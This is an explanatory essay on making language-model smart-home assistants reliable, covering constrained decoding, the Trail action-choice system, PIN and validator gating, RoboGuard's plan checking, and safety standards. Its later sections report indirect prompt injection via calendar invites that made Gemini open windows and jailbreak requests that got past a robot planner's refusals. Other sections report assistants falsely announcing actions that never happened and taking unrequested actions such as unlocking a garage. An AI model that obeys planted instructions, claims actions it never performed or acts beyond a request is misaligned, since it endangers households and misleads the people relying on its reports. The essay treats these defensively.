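Will Kurt disputed the result in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding. He found that the free and restricted versions had used different prompts, and that one of the restricted prompts told the model to use "the tool" without saying which tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with the restriction on all three tasks, including 78% against 77% on mathematics. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but the criticism of the prompts is easy to check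 and looks right.

Lee and colleagues later measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They compared free answers, answers to a prompt that asked for a format, and answers to the same prompt with blocking added. In six open models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, scored almost as well when asked for a format as when answering freely.

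Haiku 4.5 did much worse in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), where its score on hard mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to fill in a long JSON form. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Haiku kept running out of tokens before it finished the form. With four times the token allowance it reached 84.0%, and with a shorter form it lost nothing.

GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% on the same mathematics, and giving it more room did not help. When Fan forced it to answer through a tool call, it scored 10% because it wrote the arguments without reasoning first. Letting the weaker models reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Fan did not test token blocking, so these results are evidence only about the effect of requiring a format.

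In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that blocking alone cannot make the right answer less likely if the grammar allows that answer and everything else stays the same. Let $Y^*$ be the right answer and $Z_t$ the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. Then

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

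because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. The bedroom example obeys this too. Blocking raised the lamp from 1.8% to 90% and left the thermostat at 10%, so neither valid choice lost anything. The probability of the missing air conditioner simply went to the lamp.

Their experiments with open models are consistent with the proof. With the same prompt and output format, restricted answers were as good as or better than unrestricted ones, and narrowing the permitted values helped more than enforcing the format. For one puzzle with a four-letter answer, for example, the grammar allowed exactly four letters.

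The proof applies only if the right answer is on the list. If the right answer is "none" and the grammar doesn't allow "none", blocking reduces its probability to zero. The proof also assumes a single correct string, whereas Janghoon Lee's unconstrained models could decline in many different words. That probably explains why refusals fell even with "None" on the list. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, where a constraint limits the possible answers as well as their layout.

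The dispute matters little for "turn on the fan", which takes hardly any reasoning. A request to have the bedroom cool by ten o'clock takes more, and for requests like this the evidence favours letting the model reason in ordinary text and restricting only the final call. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one way of switching from ordinary text to restricted output added fewer than 15 tokens.

### How Trail picks an action

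*Trail*, from November 2026, describes a system of the same name that runs entirely in the home and in which the model never writes a call. Its decision model, JevK5, assigns a probability to each option in a list instead of generating text. JevK5 is an open alternative to Jev, the classifier that failed in Toropov's robot test, but a fixed list suits a home's devices better than it suits a robot's grasps.

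For "turn off the balcony light", Trail has the model choose a room, then a device in that room, then an operation on that device. The options come from the current registry. In a home with 12 rooms, four devices in each and five operations per device, the model compares 21 options over three steps instead of 240 at once. If a request has several parts, Trail repeats the steps for each one.

Every question also has a "none" option. Trail follows the most probable real option even if "none" scores higher, and keeps that option's original probability without renormalising. At the end it multiplies the three probabilities:

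$$c = p(\text{room}) \times p(\text{device} \mid \text{room}) \times p(\text{operation} \mid \text{room, device})$$

If this path confidence is below 0.27, Trail refuses. Here are two invented paths:

| Request | Room | Device | Operation | Path confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the balcony light" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 | Acts |
| "Turn off the light" | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.24 | Refuses |

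Suppose "none" had scored 0.18, 0.35 and 0.06 along the lower path. If Trail had removed that option and renormalised, as constrained decoding does with blocked tokens, the three probabilities along the path would have become 0.55, 0.92 and 0.96. Their product is about 0.49, and Trail would have turned off a light.

The threshold doesn't catch every ambiguous request. If the model split its probability evenly between two rooms and was certain about the rest, the path confidence would be 0.50, and Trail would pick one of the two lights. Trail refuses such a request only if the model gives enough probability to "none", which it has to learn to do. The training examples therefore include impossible requests. For "turn on the living room fan" in a home without one, the correct answers are "living room" and then "none".

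Refusing at the right times also depends on calibration. A model is well calibrated if the choices it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Trail* used about 7,000 decisions held back from training to test whether its model's probabilities needed adjusting, and found that they were best left unchanged.

If the products are as well calibrated as the single choices, a threshold of 0.27 is low, because Trail would act on a path with a confidence of 0.30, which is more likely to be wrong than right. The threshold came from test requests held back for that purpose, and *Trail*'s scoring treats a wrong action and a needless refusal as equally bad. Trail uses the same threshold for every device, although a household would surely mind a door unlocked by mistake more than an unnecessary question.

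Ordinary code handles most values. It copies a stated number, calculates "2 degrees cooler" from the current temperature, and refuses anything outside the device's range. For a vague request such as "make it a bit warmer", the model first picks from widely spaced values and then from values close to its first pick. In the example home, this raised the thermostat from 21°C to 26°C instead of the intended 22°C, Trail's only mistake on seven sample requests. The path confidence could not have prevented this mistake because it covers the room, the device and the operation, but not the value.

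Trail also does no random sampling, so the same request with the same registry, device states and stored preferences should get the same result, unless tiny rounding differences decide a near-tie or move a path confidence across the 0.27 threshold. *Trail* does not report repeated runs, so nobody has measured this consistency.

### What Trail gains and loses

*Trail* tested the system on data built from HomeBench, which has 100 simulated homes. For the Trek-Base dataset, GPT-5 reworded most of HomeBench's requests to sound more like speech. Trek-Base's 14,166 test requests come from the same homes as the training data. Trek-Robust adds about 2,000 cases in which the home or its description changes, for instance because devices have new names or the registry no longer lists what a device can do.

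The strongest competing system was a version of Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned (trained further) to write device calls directly, using about 22,000 of the adapted requests. JevK5 is built on the same model, so the comparison is mainly between choosing and writing.

| Test | Trail | Fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar homes (Trek-Base) | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Changed home or wording (Trek-Robust) | 85.3% | 69.8% |
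| – capability information missing | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| – result depends on the device's current state | 99.5% | 47.0% |
| – registry uses different command names | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| – registry enlarged to 300 to 1,000 operations | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| – new home | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| Median response time, familiar homes | 0.166 seconds | 0.531 seconds |

On familiar homes the generator is slightly better than Trail because it has learned which calls go with which phrases. Those learned associations cause errors when the home changes. When the registry no longer listed a capability that a command needed, the generator should have refused, but it did so only about a quarter of the time. Trail had far less opportunity to guess because it can only choose operations on its list.

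Its advantage on requests that depend on a device's state comes more from doing the arithmetic in code, which always subtracts 2 from 21°C correctly. A rule-based assistant would have used the same sort of code.

Trail makes an average of 5.4 choices per request but still answers quickly, because scoring a list takes less time than writing a call. Its lead over the generator is smaller on slow requests, with the slowest tenth taking at least 0.80 seconds, compared with 0.90 for the generator. VCU-LLM, a small fine-tuned model that looks up relevant devices first, was faster than both at 0.079 seconds. It scored 84.9% on familiar homes but 50.5% on Trek-Robust.

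*Trail* does not compare its system with a generator restricted by a grammar built from the current registry, with "none" as an option. Such a generator would also have avoided devices and operations that aren't in the registry. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of Trail's advantage comes from the list itself and how much from the path confidence or the code for values. *Trail* also did not test the large hosted models that companies use.

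The less a request spelled out, the worse both systems did:

| Wording | Trail | Fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Original HomeBench request | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Colloquial but explicit | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Device implied ("make the kitchen pretty dim, around 20") | 81.7% | 86.5% |
| Goal only ("it is too bright in the kitchen") | 70.3% | 77.1% |

At 20 commands a day, 99.4% means a failure about every eight days, and 70.3% means about six a day. Trail is close to dependable on the phrasing that rule-based assistants required, but much less dependable on the phrasing that language models were supposed to make possible. Some of the drop comes from the scoring. The expected response to "it is too bright in the kitchen" was to turn off the light, so a system that dimmed it instead would have been marked wrong.

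Trail does better when a request depends on something the user said earlier. It stores nicknames and preferences as records linked to particular devices, so after someone has said "call the hallway light the front light", "turn on the front light" goes straight to that device. In 100 simulated conversations, Trail handled 75.6% of the turns that depended on memory, compared with 42.5% for the generator, which had the whole conversation in its input.

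New homes remain a weakness for Trail, which failed on nearly a third of requests in the 20 homes that GPT-5 designed for this part of Trek-Robust. These homes had devices that HomeBench lacks, such as sprinklers and pet feeders, and often had two or three devices of the same type in a room. Unfamiliar layouts probably didn't cause the failures, because a version trained on only 80 of HomeBench's homes scored 86.0% on the other 20, practically the same as the version trained on all 100. Trail can read a new device from the registry without retraining, but it still has to interpret requests about that device correctly.

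## Checking an action before and after it is carried out

A model limited to a list of permitted actions can still pick the wrong one, and "unlock" is on the list for almost every smart lock. Tool gating adds checks outside the model that determine whether a proposed action may run. Ordinary code can do most of this checking, so the same proposal in the same home gets the same result every time.

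Suppose someone says "unlock the front door" and the model writes a tool call. The call could go through six checks, five before the bolt moves and one afterwards:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is an unlocking tool available here? | Any unlocking through an app or device that doesn't offer the tool | Mistakes wherever the tool does exist |
| May this person unlock the door? | A visitor or a child talking to the speaker | A resident's request that the model misread |
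| Are the device and value on the list? | A lock that doesn't exist, or a setting it can't take | The back door instead of the front |
| Do the conditions hold? | Unlocking while everyone is out, if someone wrote that rule | Cases without a rule, and faulty sensors |
| Did the user give a PIN or a "yes"? | Unlocking that nobody asked for | A person who agrees without listening |
| Did the lock's state change? | A jammed bolt or a lost message | The wrong door, if it unlocked properly |

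The bluntest of these measures is to leave out the tool. According to Google, the Gemini phone app can't unlock a door or complete any other security action that needs a PIN, and sends the user to the Google Home app instead. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell asked why Gemini on a Pixel Watch wouldn't open a garage door. A Google community specialist confirmed that Gemini blocks such actions and suggested switching back to Google Assistant, which still allowed them but was due to shut down on watches in September 2026. Some households therefore lose a command that used to work, but the Gemini app can't open the garage by misunderstanding a request.

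Checking who is speaking is harder, because anyone in the room can talk to a smart speaker. August, a lock maker, at first let people unlock doors through Siri but not through Alexa. Its chief executive told Fortune (2016) that Siri was more secure because it was tied to an individual. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* explains that Alexa's requests to a device maker now include an access token. The token gives access to the customer's account with that maker, so it identifies the household but not the person speaking.

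Conditions can use anything the home can sense. For example, a door could require a code only when the owner's electronic key fob is not nearby, which Google's *Secondary User Verification* lets device makers set up. The check then depends on the fob reader, so if someone leaves the fob on a table beside the door, anyone can open it without a code.

### Who enforces the PIN

Google requires a PIN to unlock a lock, disarm an alarm, switch a camera on or off, or open or close a door, garage, gate or window. For other actions, a device maker can ask for a yes or no instead, though Google does not recommend this for security devices.

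Alexa has similar rules. Amazon leaves voice unlocking off by default. Consumer Reports wrote when the feature arrived that owners must re-enter their account password and set a PIN to turn it on, and must then say the PIN each time they use it. Amazon also requires customers to turn on voice disarming before they can use it, and to use a code for it.

In Google's example for a lock, the exchange goes like this:

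1. Google Assistant sends an unlock request to the lock maker's service.
2. The service returns an error code, which means that it needs a PIN.
3. Assistant asks the user for the security code.
4. Assistant sends the request again with the number.
5. The service checks the number. If it is right, the door unlocks. If it is wrong, the service returns another error, and Assistant asks again.

The lock maker's service enforces the PIN, so a language model can't skip it the way it could skip the written instruction to confirm in Amazon's restaurant-booking example. The PIN also has to stay out of the text the model reads. If it remained in the conversation history, the model could put it into a later call without asking anyone.

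Asking for a PIN can also expose a misunderstanding. In the *Trail* example where a model unlocked the front door before securing it for the night, a rule requiring a PIN to unlock the door would have made the smart speaker ask for one, which would surprise someone who was trying to lock up. But a correct PIN shows only that the person speaking knows it, and anyone within earshot can learn it.

A yes-or-no question works best if software builds it from the action itself. In another of Google's examples, a user tells an air conditioner to switch to heating. The device returns the settings it is about to use, and Assistant asks whether the user wants heating at 28 degrees. The user never mentioned 28 degrees and can now object. If a language model wrote the question separately from the command, the question could mention 20 degrees while the command set 28.

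### A reply built from the lock's answer

After the PIN, the lock still has to turn. In Amazon's interface for locks, the maker's service has to answer a successful command with the lock's state, or return an error. If the lock needs more than five seconds, the service first sends a message that the answer will come later. A short program can turn each answer into a fixed sentence (the sentences here are invented):

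| Answer from the lock's service | Spoken reply |
|---|---|
| UNLOCKED | "The front door is unlocked." |
| LOCKED | "The front door is still locked." |
| JAMMED | "The front door's lock is jammed." |
| Answer will come later | "I'm trying to unlock the front door." |
| Error, or no answer in time | "I couldn't confirm that the front door unlocked." |

This prevents a false confirmation because the program outputs "is unlocked" only after receiving the state UNLOCKED. If a language model writes "Done, the door is open" without making a call, the program discards that sentence. Under this rule, the Wear OS watches could not have announced that they had switched off the air conditioning, since no device had reported a change.

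The fixed sentence also names the device that changed. If the model chose the back door by mistake, the user hears "The back door is unlocked" and can lock it again.

The accuracy of the system's reply depends on what the device reports. A lock can report LOCKED when its bolt is out but the door is ajar, so a careful system would also need a contact sensor on the frame. Some devices report less. In Google's example of dimming a light, the final response contains the word SUCCESS but not the brightness. SUCCESS may mean only that the manufacturer's server accepted the message, in which case the accurate reply is "I've sent the command."

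The timing of a check also matters. If someone asks for the bathroom fan to run for 15 minutes, a check straight after the command will show the fan running as it should. Only a second check 15 minutes later can reveal that the model never scheduled the switch-off.

### Hewitt's validator

For *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) built a home assistant that runs entirely on a local computer. Between the language model and the devices is a validator, which Hewitt calls a deterministic gatekeeper. It consists of a file that describes the home and a short program that compares each proposed change with the file. In the sample file, the front door lock can be set to "locked" or "unlocked", and the heating to between 14 and 35°C in half-degree steps. The program rejects unknown devices, unknown attributes and values outside the permitted options.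 If only part of a proposal is wrong, it blocks that part and lets the rest through.

Hewitt tested the whole system by playing recordings of 390 commands through a laptop's loudspeakers. Some of the recordings had music or a television in the background. The model was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 14B, and the gatekeeper stepped in on 35 commands:

| Reason for blocking | Cases |
|---|---|
| Setting not among the device's options | 16 |
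| Attribute the device doesn't have | 12 |
| Number outside the range | 5 |
| Device that doesn't exist | 2 |

One of the blocked calls would have set the air conditioning to 95. The speaker in the recording had asked for 95, so the model had interpreted the words correctly. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, needed blocking on 7.7% of commands, compared with 9.2% for the larger one, but it also proposed fewer changes overall.

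With the gatekeeper in place, 82.1% of the 390 commands had a valid result, so about 70 still went wrong. The gatekeeper can't supply a missing action or detect that the model chose the wrong lamp. The 82.1% may also be too high. Hewitt passed the expected answers through the same rules before scoring, so if a rule wrongly blocked a reasonable request, the test counted the blocked result as correct.

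In an earlier experiment in the thesis, run without the gatekeeper, the model responded to a command about protecting the home by turning on the security camera, locking the front door and setting the garage door to "unlocked". Its explanation was "Enabled security measures to guard the home." A gatekeeper that accepts both settings for a lock would allow all three changes, even though unlocking the garage door was unwanted. Hewitt suggests adding permissions for individual users and rules about combinations, such as one that stops anyone disabling the security system at night, but the tested version had neither.

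Hewitt's design can also falsely confirm an action, because the speaker reads out an explanation that the model writes before the gatekeeper checks the action. When someone asked to lock a window that could only open and close, the model proposed the setting "locked" and wrote "Locked the bedroom window as requested." The gatekeeper rejects that setting, but the speaker could still announce that the window was locked. In a separate review of 390 explanations, Hewitt found 12 that did not match the changes the model had proposed.

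The system used lights on a circuit board in place of real appliances, so the test provides no evidence about jammed locks or lost connections. Its main contribution is a count of how often the model generated a command that a simple list could catch, which was about one in eleven.

### Testing a robot's plan against formal rules

Checks on single calls can't catch a missing step, such as locking the front door again after a delivery. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, can express this requirement:

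$$\Box(\text{unlock} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{lock})$$

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some later point". The formula requires that whenever the door unlocks, it locks again later. Software can test a finished plan against the formula and reject it if it leaves out the locking step.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied rules of this type to robots that take instructions from a language model, building on earlier software that monitors programs as they run. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that such methods usually need someone to write every rule in advance. Their system, RoboGuard, starts from three general rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A separate language model, which does not see the user's words, applies these rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes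 specific formulas. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the formulas and, if the plan breaks one, replaces it with a safe plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit, in ten wordings each and in three types of simulated surroundings. The robot's planner used GPT-4o. These are the shares of attempts that produced unsafe behaviour:

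| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request designed to get past the model's refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Same, by an attacker who can see inside the guard | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not stop any of the safe tasks. On a real robot it blocked all 35 harmful requests, but with so few trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

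Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the conventional software enforces the formulas exactly. The failures came from the language model that writes the formulas, which sometimes left out a rule, for instance one that depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, unsafe behaviour in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% at a higher temperature.

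The guard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while its map showed nobody, then generated a rule against approaching the person once the robot detected one. It would not have generated that rule if the robot's camera had missed the person. A home has few devices, and its surroundings change less than a roaming robot's, so people could probably write the most important rules by hand and avoid using the second model.

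### Instructions hidden in messages and calendars

A rule-based assistant could read a calendar entry aloud without risk of obeying it, because it compared only the user's spoken words with its list of commands. A language model receives the user's words and the calendar entry in one input, and may treat a sentence in the entry as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The checks described so far were mostly designed to catch honest mistakes, but in an injection an attacker may have chosen the action.

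In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated the problem on assistants powered by Gemini. The project's website lists opening the windows, switching on the boiler and turning off a light among the results in a home. According to Android Authority, Google had known about the problem since February 2025 and worked with the researchers on fixes.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes several defences. Google trained Gemini to resist hidden instructions and began to introduce separate models that look for them in emails and files. Gemini may also ask users to confirm risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, and it notifies them when a defence has stopped something. The separate models can miss some malicious text, just as a spam filter can, so the confirmation step has to catch what they miss.

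By April 2026, Google had put some of its defences into fixed rules. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes a central policy engine that governs confirmations and how tools may be chained. Google can change these settings faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rate.

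Restricting the model to a fixed list of actions limits what a hidden instruction can make it do, but a smart home's list may well include opening a window, which a hidden instruction could still trigger.

The software therefore has to shorten the list when the model reads text from outside. If someone asks for a summary of the day's appointments, the software could offer the model the calendar and no household devices. The model then couldn't open the window, even if a hidden instruction told it to. Requests that need both the calendar and a device, such as "turn on the heating before my first guest arrives", are harder. For those, the software could fix the device and the operation from the user's own words before the model reads the calendar, and let the model take only a time from it.

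### What the checks cost

Confirmations lose their value when people have to give too many. Suppose a household uses voice commands to unlock a door twice a day, and the model proposes the wrong door once in every 1,000 requests. On average, people would say "yes" for about 500 days before the right answer was "no", and by then they would probably be answering without listening. They would form this habit faster if the system also asked about every lamp. Entering a PIN takes more effort than saying "yes", but it can also become a reflex.

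Most of the delay comes from devices and extra models. Comparing a value with a range takes almost no time. Locks can take several seconds to respond and turn, as August's Andy Rothfusz explained in an article by Amazon, so a system has to wait that long before it can truthfully say "The door is unlocked." Hewitt's whole system took an average of 2.7 seconds to update a device after a command ended, including a one-second pause to make sure the person had finished speaking. RoboGuard adds one language model call of about 4,300 tokens each time it checks a plan.

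Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Hewitt's gatekeeper needs a description of every device in the home, including its attributes and permitted values. A new type of task, such as creating an automation, needs new checking code. Hewitt considers the system most suitable for small and medium-sized homes.

Strict rules also reject commands that are nearly right, such as one that uses "light" for a lamp. Hewitt proposes correcting these automatically, for instance by matching similar names or moving a number to the nearest permitted value. Moving the number would have changed the request for 95 to 35°C, the highest permitted setting, without the user's confirmation. Sending the error back to the model lets it request clarification from the user, but takes time and can lead to repeated failures.

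PIN rules protect against unlocking a door by mistake, but they usually don't cover locking, because a locked door seems safe. IoTGPT's unrequested command to lock an empty house named a real device, used a permitted value and broke no obvious rule, so it would have passed every check in the chain.

A check that runs before an action can't help if the model never proposes the action. It can block a command to unlock a door, but it can't detect that the door was left unlocked unless someone has written a separate rule that tests the lock every night. Google tells users of the Gemini app that home controls are for convenience only, and warns them not to rely on Gemini where someone could get hurt if a device fails to start or stop.

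## Which actions should not be left to free-form model judgement

Google's warning about Gemini leaves each user to work out which commands could hurt someone if they fail. A designer can settle some of this in advance, with a rule that a language model never has the final say over certain actions. The case for such a rule has three premises:

1. Some wrong actions, and some failures to act, do harm that nobody can undo.
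2. The acceptable failure rate for these actions is lower than testing can establish for a system that accepts open-ended language.
3. A fixed way of doing the same thing exists and costs little.

If all three are true of an action, the model's decision should not take effect without a further check. The model could still interpret what the person wants, propose an action for someone to approve, or choose one from a fixed list and leave the checks to other software.

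### How well the premises hold

Whether people can undo an action depends partly on when they notice it. If a door unlocks by mistake, someone who hears the bolt can lock it again in a second, but if nobody notices until morning, locking it won't bring back anything stolen overnight. A cancelled alarm is easy to set again, but only if someone notices before it was due to ring.

The second premise holds only for very strict targets, since a large company could use a simulated home to run the 30,000 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Finding the right requests to test is harder. OpenAI had this problem with Auto-review, an automatic reviewer of the actions that its programming agent Codex submits for approval. Ordinary use inside the company included too few dangerous situations, so OpenAI tested safety partly on synthetic ones. Similarly, people rarely say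 things that a model might mistake for a command to unlock the door, so testers have to invent them and can't tell how often they would come up in real homes.

The third premise is often true because the old assistants had a fixed path, but companies don't always keep it. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, Joe describes using a shortcut in Android Auto to unlock his door while pulling into the driveway. Google asked for a PIN, checked it and opened the lock. This stopped working when Gemini arrived, and Joe found the lock app's location-based unlocking "very hit or miss". The argument doesn't require Google to remove the command, because Gemini could pass the request on and the lock maker's service could still ask for the PIN.

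Some actions have no fixed path to keep. Nobody can write a rule for "find a restaurant my parents would like and book it", although a rule can cover the payment at the end.

### Comparing the expected losses

Caution has a price too, so a fair comparison includes the loss from failing to act. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action, $W$ the loss if the system acts when it shouldn't, and $M$ the loss if it doesn't act when it should. Acting has the lower expected loss when

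$$(1-p)\,W < p\,M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

Suppose the model is 99% sure that someone wants the front door unlocked. In this invented example, having to get up to open the door is a loss of 1, and having to say a PIN is a loss of 0.2. An unwanted unlocking is a loss of 500 on average, because it usually does no harm but occasionally lets in a burglar. Unlocking at once is then better than doing nothing only if $p$, the probability that the person wants the door unlocked, is above 500/501, or about 99.8%, which is higher than the model's 99%.

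A third option is to ask for the PIN. We assume that when nobody wanted the door unlocked, someone still gives the PIN 2% of the time.

| Response | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock at once | 0.01 × 500 | 5.0 |
| Do nothing | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |
| Ask for the PIN | 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.02 × 500 | 0.3 |

Unlocking immediately would be better than asking for a PIN only if the model were wrong about fewer than one unlock request in 2,450. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 7,350 trials without an error, which is quite feasible. If an unwanted unlocking cost 50,000 instead of 500, the limit would be one in 245,000 and the test would need about 735,000 trials. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the average cost of an unwanted unlocking, which nobody knows well.

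The same formula gives the opposite policy for calls for help. If an unnecessary call does 5 units of harm and failing to make a needed one does 10,000, calling is better whenever the chance that someone needs help is above about 1 in 2,000.

The formula also implies that, if the system's confidences are accurate, acting at the 0.27 threshold in *Trail* makes sense only where a needless refusal is about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong action, which is hardly true of a lock or an oven.

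A designer can make this comparison once for each type of action, with a cautious estimate of $p$, and put the result into fixed code. If software made the comparison for every request, $p$ would have to come from the model, and a model that has misread a request may still be very confident in its reading.

### New abilities against perfect accuracy

Dhruv Jain, a Michigan computer scientist, doubts that language models will ever match the old technology's accuracy on simple commands. In an article that Digitpatrox reposted, he asks whether high accuracy with a wider range of abilities is worth more than perfect accuracy alone.

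Losing some reliability may well be worthwhile for the assistant as a whole. A household could easily be better off with an assistant that handles dozens more useful requests but no longer carries out one command reliably. People often accept imperfect help from each other, and someone who can finally control the heating without memorising a device name might gladly repeat an occasional command.

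A company can decide separately for each action how much freedom to give the model. It can let the model handle music, lights and bedtime stories freely while still requiring a PIN for the lock. The household keeps nearly all of the new capabilities, though a long request that includes a protected action may go somewhat less smoothly.

Jain also expects companies to release products early, collect data and improve them, "at the cost of those few years of people wrestling with it". That is tolerable for a music player but not for a lock, because some of the failures companies learned from would be burglaries.

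### When fixed rules do the harm

Fixed rules can also cause irreversible harm. The Verge's writer notes that the old assistants would generally turn on the lights "provided you used precise nomenclature". That requirement is an annoyance with lights, but a person who has fallen, or whose speech is slurred after a stroke, may say "I can't get up" or manage only half a sentence. A system that responds only to "call for help" will do nothing, and the person may lie there for hours.

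Fixed phrases miss some pleas for help. This is a decisive objection to keeping language models out of emergencies, but a much weaker objection to keeping fixed phrases alongside a model. Suppose the phrases alone would miss 30% of pleas, and a model that checks everything else catches nine out of ten of the pleas they miss. The combined system would miss 3%. Adding the model makes things worse only if it can block or delay a plea that the phrases would have caught, so fixed code should act on those phrases before the model sees them.

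Whenever failing to act is more dangerous than acting, not only in emergencies, the model should be able to add ways to trigger the action but not remove existing ones.

### Whether better measurements will lift the ban

A third objection is that models keep getting more reliable, so a rule that no evidence could change would eventually do more harm than good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an automated test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The share of attacks that succeeded fell to about an eighteenth of its previous level. In realistic browsing and office tests, Astra was also significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions.

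A rate of 0.21% is still high if attackers can keep trying. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. In a correction to the alignment part of the document, OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

*Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university textbook chapter by Lundteigen, describes a procedure safety engineers use to decide whether to trust devices in industrial safety systems based on their operating record. There is no agreed amount of experience required, but the certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications, which takes 3.4 years with 1,000 devices in use.

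A million smart speakers would reach that total in 30 hours, but they would spend most of that time waiting, and an hour in which nobody mentions the door is no evidence about unlocking it. The manufacturer also needs complete records of failures, including those that customers never report. Google and Amazon change their assistants often, and Lundteigen points out that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the data.

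The objection is right that, in principle, enough evidence could justify letting a model unlock doors without a PIN. But the company would have to count real unlock requests, find out which ones went wrong, and keep the model unchanged afterwards.

### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and the requirements get stricter at each level.

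Specialists describe the standard's position on AI differently. Lundteigen writes that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard's software part does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" means engineers should avoid a technique and justify any use of it. On that definition, the standard strongly discourages AI above SIL 1 but doesn't quite ban it. The blog post also quotes a clause that accepts AI in support of supervisory actions.

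Lundteigen's reasons for the restriction apply well to a language model. Engineers specify a conventional safety system explicitly, but an AI system's specification is implicit in its training data. Engineers can't review the AI system's code in the usual way, the system is hard to understand, and it may behave unexpectedly if its training data was incomplete. Only the last reason is mainly about the failure rate, so a model with an excellent test record would still fall short on the others.

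Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* divides AI software into classes. The new edition covers class I, but covers class II only with extra requirements from a companion series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. One part of that series, on application examples (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*), was still a committee draft in April 2026. Lundteigen's reasons suggest that a large language model would be hard to fit into class I.

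Most home commands are outside the standard, since it doesn't cover a system that can keep the risk tolerable by itself with less than SIL 1. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) may be more relevant to homes. This technical report also covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A lock that checks its own PIN is a small example of this.

### What EU machinery law requires

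The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It will replace a directive from 2006. Several of its requirements limit what a language model could do in a factory robot:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
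- A machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for starting it. Machines in automatic mode can be an exception if this creates no hazard.
- The stop control has priority over the start controls.

Another requirement is that if one control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to take and ask for confirmation where necessary. Although the wording suggests buttons and levers, the requirement fits voice commands well, because a microphone connected to a language model can trigger almost anything the machine can do.

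The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This may not cover a language model that stops learning before the machine is sold.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical duties for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must still add these more detailed rules to the Regulation, and they must apply from 2 August 2028.

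These duties will apply to only some machines. According to a UK government memorandum in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, AI features purely for convenience or automation do not count as safety functions. The government expects that few machines currently meet the high-risk conditions. However, a voice interface that starts a machine could be more than a convenience if a misunderstanding might injure someone.

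### What AI developers require

OpenAI's policies for its agents combine refusals, confirmations and monitoring. The *Operator System Card* describes an early OpenAI agent that used a computer by looking at the screen and moving a cursor. The agent was designed to refuse some high-risk tasks and ask for confirmation before critical actions. In July 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained its newer ChatGPT agent to ask permission before online purchases and, for the time being, to refuse tasks such as banking.

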